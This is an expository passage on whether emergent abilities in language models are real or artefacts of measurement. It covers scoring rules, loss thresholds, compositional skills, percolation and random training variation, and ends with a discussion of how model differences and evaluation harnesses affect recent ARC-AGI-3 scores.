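Schaeffer and colleagues tested their argument on four GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy on the longer answers rose sharply with model size. When they measured how far the same answers were from the correct ones, token by token, performance improved smoothly. With more test questions, even the smallest model's accuracy was above chance.

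"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of the abilities that others had labelled emergent appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice. For the LaMDA models, the jumps disappeared when the Brier score, which measures the squared error in the predicted probabilities, replaced multiple-choice marks.

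Wei and colleagues had already considered part of this objection. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers fell even among small models whose scores were near chance. But they did not think a lack of partial credit could explain all the jumps, because jumps also occurred on tasks where the model only has to choose a category.

Scoring can account for the shape of the curve for three-digit addition, but not for why the model improved so quickly on single digits. If answers have three digits and errors are independent, accuracies of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to 22%, 43% and 93% for a single digit. These single-digit accuracies rise fairly steadily with the logarithm of model size. But the loss per digit falls by a factor of 11 between 13 and 175 billion parameters. With the exponent of 0.34 that the Chinchilla study found for ordinary text, it would have fallen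 by a factor of only 2.4, and accuracy on whole answers would have reached about 35%.

A smooth curve can also be misleading if the measure ignores what makes an answer good. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of 10 + 11. A measure that compares digits treats the answers 22 and 11 as equally good because each has one digit wrong by one, even though 22 is one away from the correct answer, 21, and 11 is ten away.

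### Thresholds in continuous measures

Some thresholds remain when researchers use continuous measures. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They compared each model's training loss with its scores on 12 sets of questions.

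On eight of the twelve test sets, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four (MMLU, a similar Chinese exam and two versions of a set of maths word problems), scores stayed near chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then climbed gradually. The threshold was the same for models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, so a small model could reach it with enough training.

For the two exams, Du and colleagues also measured the probability of the correct option, which is continuous, and found that it began to rise at the same threshold. The Brier score was less clear, because it had already improved before the threshold. They point out that this improvement need not reflect any learning about the answers. For example, a model that puts all its probability on one randomly chosen option out of four has an average Brier score of 1.5. If it gives each option 25% instead, the score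 improves to 0.75, although the model is no better at identifying the right option.

These results make it unlikely that scoring explains every threshold, but they show a bend in the curve rather than a sudden jump. The value of 2.2 also depends on the training text and how the models split it into tokens, so it would not apply to other model families.

Models with the same loss performed about equally well, whatever their size. This also counts against the idea that an ability appears once features reach a certain density. If models with equal loss represent about the same features, the narrower models must pack them more tightly, so the ability would have appeared at different densities. Nobody measured the features in these models, so that assumption is untested.

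Barez and colleagues conclude that the choice of measure explains some but not all reported jumps. They cite sharp changes in continuous measures, in the loss on single examples and in internal representations. Many of these changes happen during a single training run. For example, *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous breaks in several continuous measures, including word length. A sudden change during training need not produce a sudden change with model size, because a smaller model might go through the same change later in training.

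### Abilities that depend on several others

The ten-step example can apply to the model's abilities as well as to the scoring. If a task needs several abilities at once, the model cannot do it until it has all of them. Okawa, Lubana and colleagues studied this in diffusion models in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023), using a setup much like the one in which Park and colleagues later found hidden abilities.

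The images showed circles or triangles that were red or blue and large or small. The models trained on four of the eight combinations. Three of the other four differed from the closest training combination in one property, and the small blue triangle differed in two. The researchers trained three classifiers to judge the shape, colour and size of each generated image, and multiplied their probabilities to get a score.

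The model could draw combinations that differed in one property after about 20 passes through the training data, and small blue triangles after about 40. By then it had been drawing the right shape and size for some time, but had kept making the triangles red, the more common colour. The score for small blue triangles rose suddenly, while the average of the probabilities for shape, size and colour rose smoothly.

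Okawa and colleagues explain the jump with a simple formula. If a model learns each of n basic abilities with probability p at every training step, and never forgets them, the probability that it has all of them after t steps is

(1 − (1 − p)ᵗ)ⁿ

With p = 0.05, this gives the following approximate numbers of steps.

| Abilities needed, n | 10% chance of having all | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
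| 1 | 2 | 14 | 45 |
| 10 | 31 | 53 | 89 |
| 100 | 74 | 97 | 134 |

If a task needs ten times as many abilities, the halfway point comes only about 40 steps later. The rise takes more steps when more abilities are needed, but it looks much sharper on the logarithmic axis that researchers use for scale. Going from 10% to 90% takes a 22-fold increase in training when the task needs one ability, and less than a twofold increase when it needs 100.

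Because the score is a product of separate scores, Schaeffer and colleagues' objection applies here too. Whether partial credit is appropriate depends on the purpose. A red triangle is useless to someone who asked for a blue one, but a researcher forecasting when the model will succeed would learn more from the separate scores. The model's late improvement in colour was real under either measure. The experiment varied training time, not model size, so it supports the mechanism but doesn't show that the mechanism caused the jumps between language models.

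Density could affect each factor in the product. Suppose a layer stores its features along random directions, 100 of them are active, and a decision depends on reading ten features correctly, each with a threshold of 0.5. If the errors are independent, widening the layer has this effect:

| Width, m | One reading correct | All ten correct |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 79% | 9% |
| 512 | 87% | 25% |
| 1,024 | 95% | 57% |
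| 2,048 | 98.8% | 89% |
| 4,096 | 99.9% | 99% |

The layer stores the same features at every width, so it stores fewer features per dimension as it widens and the ability appears. The extra width helps by reducing interference.

Density appears to jump with width when only readable features are counted. If the layer stores 10,000 features and a reading must be correct 98% of the time, density is zero up to a width of 1,024, about 4.9 at 2,048 and 2.4 at 4,096. The apparent jump comes from the 98% requirement, since the accuracy of single readings improves smoothly with width. A density measure with an accuracy threshold can therefore make smooth improvement look sudden, as exact-match scoring does.

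### Skills learned in order of frequency

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that knowledge comes in discrete units called quanta, which a model either has or lacks, and that models learn the most frequently used quanta first. If the frequencies of use follow a power law, the average loss does too, even though each quantum is learned all at once.

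Doubling the number of quanta may lower the average loss only slightly, as with the toy networks that represent only their most common features. But a model that grows from 1,000 to 2,000 quanta goes from failing to passing a test that depends only on the 1,500th. The overall loss still falls smoothly because each quantum contributes little to it.

The same theory can explain both sudden jumps and gradual progress. If a test needs several quanta, the model succeeds only once it has learned the rarest of them, so its score can jump. This is a version of the product in the previous mechanism. On tests where each extra quantum improves a prediction a little, the score rises smoothly.

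Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on artificial problems made up of many separate subtasks, some much more common than others. The networks learned each subtask abruptly, while the average loss followed a power law. However, the researchers had built these discrete units, or quanta, into the data. Language may not divide so neatly, and it is harder to list the quanta in a language model without first deciding what counts as one.

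The theory requires larger models to learn more quanta in total but does not specify where the extra capacity comes from. A wider layer could represent more features at the same density, or a layer of the same width could pack them more tightly. The smaller model could also lack capacity in its weights, since a model may represent "Dallas" and "Texas" without having stored the link between them. To show that density caused a jump, researchers would have to find that the smaller model had no readable direction for a feature the test requires. If it had the direction but lacked the weights to use it, extra density would not help.

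### Combining skills

*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) works out what the smooth fall in loss implies for combinations of skills. Arora and Goyal assume that each piece of text draws on a random set of skills, and that a model's avoidable loss reflects its failures to use them.

In a simplified version of their argument, a model that fails on each skill with a small probability e fails on a task that needs k skills with a probability of about ke. With about a 10% risk of failure, it can combine five skills if it fails on each 2% of the time, or ten if it fails on each 1% of the time. Halving the error rate therefore doubles the number of skills the model can combine at the same risk. With a scaling exponent of 0.34, halving the error rate takes about eight times as many parameters.

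The number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of skills being combined. With 100 skills, there are about 75 million sets of five and 17 trillion sets of ten. No training text could contain an example of every set of ten, so a model that can handle most of them must be able to combine skills it has not seen together. In this account, the number of skills a model can combine grows steadily with scale, but scores may rise steeply on a test that requires a fixed, large number of them.

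In the Skill-Mix test, which Arora and Goyal developed with other researchers, a model writes a short text on a given topic using a set number of skills, such as metaphor, chosen at random from a list of about 100. GPT-4 did reasonably well with five skills, while other models of the time failed with fewer. The researchers calculated that GPT-4 was unlikely to have seen most of these combinations of skills and topic in its training text, which is good evidence that it could combine skills in new ways. Skill-Mix does not test whether a falling loss produced that ability in the way the theory describes. Language models also graded the texts, which adds some uncertainty.

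Using several skills at once may require more active features, which increases interference. In Garg and colleagues' worst-case result, doubling the number of active features nearly quadruples the width that a linear readout needs. A model would then have to represent fewer features per dimension. But a language model may not need to hold all the skills in one activation vector, because a writer can use a metaphor in one sentence and a different device in the next.

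### When enough links connect a structure

Percolation theory describes how scattered links join into one large network. Lubana and colleagues used it to explain sudden learning in a small GPT-style model that they trained on a constant supply of new sentences from an artificial language.

The language had a grammar and a set of rules about which words go together. For instance, a man can walk but a telephone cannot. There were 900 entities and 18,000 properties, divided equally into ten classes. The model had to write valid sentences, put scrambled sentences in order and build sentences around given words. It learned in three phases:

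1. After about 100 training steps, it wrote grammatical sentences.
2. After about 1,000, it suddenly learned which subjects, verbs and objects fit together, going from almost no correct combinations to nearly all. Its performance on the other two tasks jumped soon afterwards.
3. After about 10,000, it began to improve at matching entities with descriptions such as "tall".

In the third phase, memorising the pairs in the training sentences could have given at most about 20% accuracy. The model reached 30 to 35%, so it must have inferred some pairs it had never seen.

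Percolation could explain how a model infers pairs it has never seen. Each pair in the training text is a link between an entity and a property. Suppose the model has seen "man" with "walk" and "stoic", and "lawyer" with "walk". The shared property suggests that "man" and "lawyer" belong to the same class, so a lawyer can probably be stoic too. Longer chains of links can connect more distant pairs.

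In this language, a class has 90 entities and 1,800 properties, which makes 162,000 possible pairs. If the model has seen each pair with probability q, an entity has links to 1,800q properties on average, and each of those has links to 90q entities. One entity therefore leads to about 162,000q² others. If this number is below 1, chains soon die out and the links form many small clusters. If it is above 1, a single cluster spreads through much of the class. The threshold is

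q = 1/√162,000 ≈ 0.25%

or only about 400 pairs. With 300 pairs, each entity leads to about 0.6 others, and with 600 it leads to 2.2.

The formula also predicts that a class with four times as many properties needs twice as many links. In the experiments, adding descriptive properties delayed the third phase but did not affect the second, which does not depend on them. Lubana and colleagues report that the theory predicts how the transition moves. The largest cluster grows continuously from the threshold, so the transition is a bend in the curve, like the toy-model transition with width, and not a jump. The theory also idealises the model by assuming it can follow chains of any length.

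The jump needs no increase in width or density, because the network stays the same size and only the training data grow. Learning the classes might reduce the number of features the network needs. A network that stores every pair separately must store 162,000 items for one class, while one that has learned the class only needs to store which of the 1,890 entities and properties belong to it.

Lubana and colleagues argue that an ability should count as emergent only if several tasks improve together and the model learns a structure that explains why. Krakauer and colleagues would use the word only when the network forms new, more compact internal representations, whether or not the change is abrupt. Under their definition, adding more features per dimension would not be enough. A model that replaced thousands of separate facts with a few general variables could qualify even if its score rose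 smoothly.

### Differences between training runs

Developers usually train only one large model of each size, so chance can also produce a jump. Suppose the probability that a model acquires an ability during training rises gradually with size, from 10% to 40%, 60% and 90% across four sizes. If a developer trains one model of each size, there is a 68% chance that the smaller models will all lack the ability and the larger ones will all have it. There is a 28% chance that a larger model will lack the ability when a smaller one has it.

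In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. They repeated the training hundreds of times from different random starting points. At many model sizes, the runs fell into two clusters, one that had learned a general method and one that had not. As model size increased, the most common result jumped from failure to success, while the average rose more smoothly.

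To check whether scoring caused the clusters, the researchers replaced exact-match accuracy with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token in the answer. The two clusters remained. So each model either learned the method or failed to learn it, and only the success rate of training changed gradually.

There was also a minimum size. Successful runs first appeared at three layers, or at two attention heads per layer (units that each direct attention in their own way), well below the size at which most runs succeeded. Models with a single layer never learned to add longer numbers, however wide they were, although they were perfect on numbers of the training length. They lacked depth, so more features per dimension would not have helped. The threshold of two heads is harder to interpret, since a second head adds both another pattern of attention and more dimensions.

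Training large models hundreds of times is too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues instead took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and reset the last attention layer and the output weights to random values. They then trained the models further on mixtures of news and MMLU questions. They repeated this process 80 times for each mixture.

When 10% of the training data were MMLU questions, the smaller model's runs split into two clusters. Runs in one cluster scored close to 0% because they did not give valid answers, while runs in the other scored at or above the 25% expected by chance. With the same mixture, all runs of the larger model scored around chance or above. The smaller model's loss on the correct answers also formed two clusters. These jumps came mainly from learning to answer in the right format. The runs shared most of their original weights, so they may have varied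 less than models trained from scratch.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that abilities compete for capacity in small models, and that the starting values of the weights and the order of the data determine which ones a model learns. This would fit the results of Guo and colleagues, whose narrow toy networks represented only some of a set of equally common features. Density could matter here, because packing features more tightly would leave fewer of them out. But the clusters alone are not evidence for this, since abilities could also compete for layers, attention heads or weights.

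### The density of reasoning states

One theory uses the word "density" in a different sense. Gan, Hao and Liu (2026), in *Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?*, treat a model's written reasoning as a path through a space of meanings, in which each state consists of the question and the steps so far. They define the density ρ as the number of valid states per unit of volume in this space. They derive that density grows exponentially with the number of reasoning tokens, K, and that the distance between neighbouring states shrinks:

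ρ(K) ∝ cᴷ, distance ∝ ρ^(−1/D)

where c is a constant greater than 1 and D is the dimension of the space. If c is 2 and D is 10, ten more tokens make the states 1,024 times as dense and halve the distance between neighbours.

This density increases with the length of the reasoning, not the size of the model, so the result does not show that larger models have denser reasoning states. The growth follows from the assumption that the number of ways to express the same step grows exponentially with the number of tokens. But different wordings of one step do not give a model new distinctions to act on.

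Gan and colleagues describe their definitions as theoretical tools, not computable quantities. They also suggest a link to emergent abilities, but their density does not measure activations or count the features that a readout can recover. To support the claim about larger models, researchers would have to compare models of different sizes on the same problems and show that the larger ones represent more distinguishable intermediate steps.

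### The rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores

Jumps in ability are hard to attribute to representation, as recent scores on ARC-AGI-3 show. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of game-like environments without instructions, in which players must work out the rules and the goal. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, humans can solve all the environments. When the test was released in March 2026, the best score by a leading AI model was 0.50%, from Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September on the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games.

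Part of this rise could come from small improvements in each decision multiplying over a game. Suppose the score were the share of games solved and each game took 20 correct decisions in a row. The three scores would then correspond to getting 77%, 94% and 98% of decisions right. To test this explanation, researchers would need the models' results on individual decisions, preferably from several attempts at each game.

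The harness also affects the score. On the same day in September, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%, a gain of 37 percentage points, with a second harness that uses features OpenAI designed to manage the model's context. The model was the same, so the gain cannot come from a change in how dense its weights allow its representations to be. The second harness may have kept useful information available for longer or presented it in a form the model could use more easily.

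The models also come from different developers and probably differ in width, depth, training data and how much they were trained on similar tasks. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published enough detail to separate these causes. A fair comparison would need models that differ in as few of these ways as possible, with several training runs of each to rule out chance.

Researchers would then have to choose features that a game requires, such as which object the player controls or what happens when two objects touch, and test whether the same kind of readout recovers more of them per dimension from the better model's activations. Finding more would only show a correlation. To show that these features caused the higher score, researchers would have to add enough interference to the better model to make them as hard to read as in the weaker one, then check whether its score falls by about the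 gap between the two models. Changing other directions by the same amount should lower the score much less. Outside researchers cannot run these tests on closed models such as these because they do not have access to the activations.
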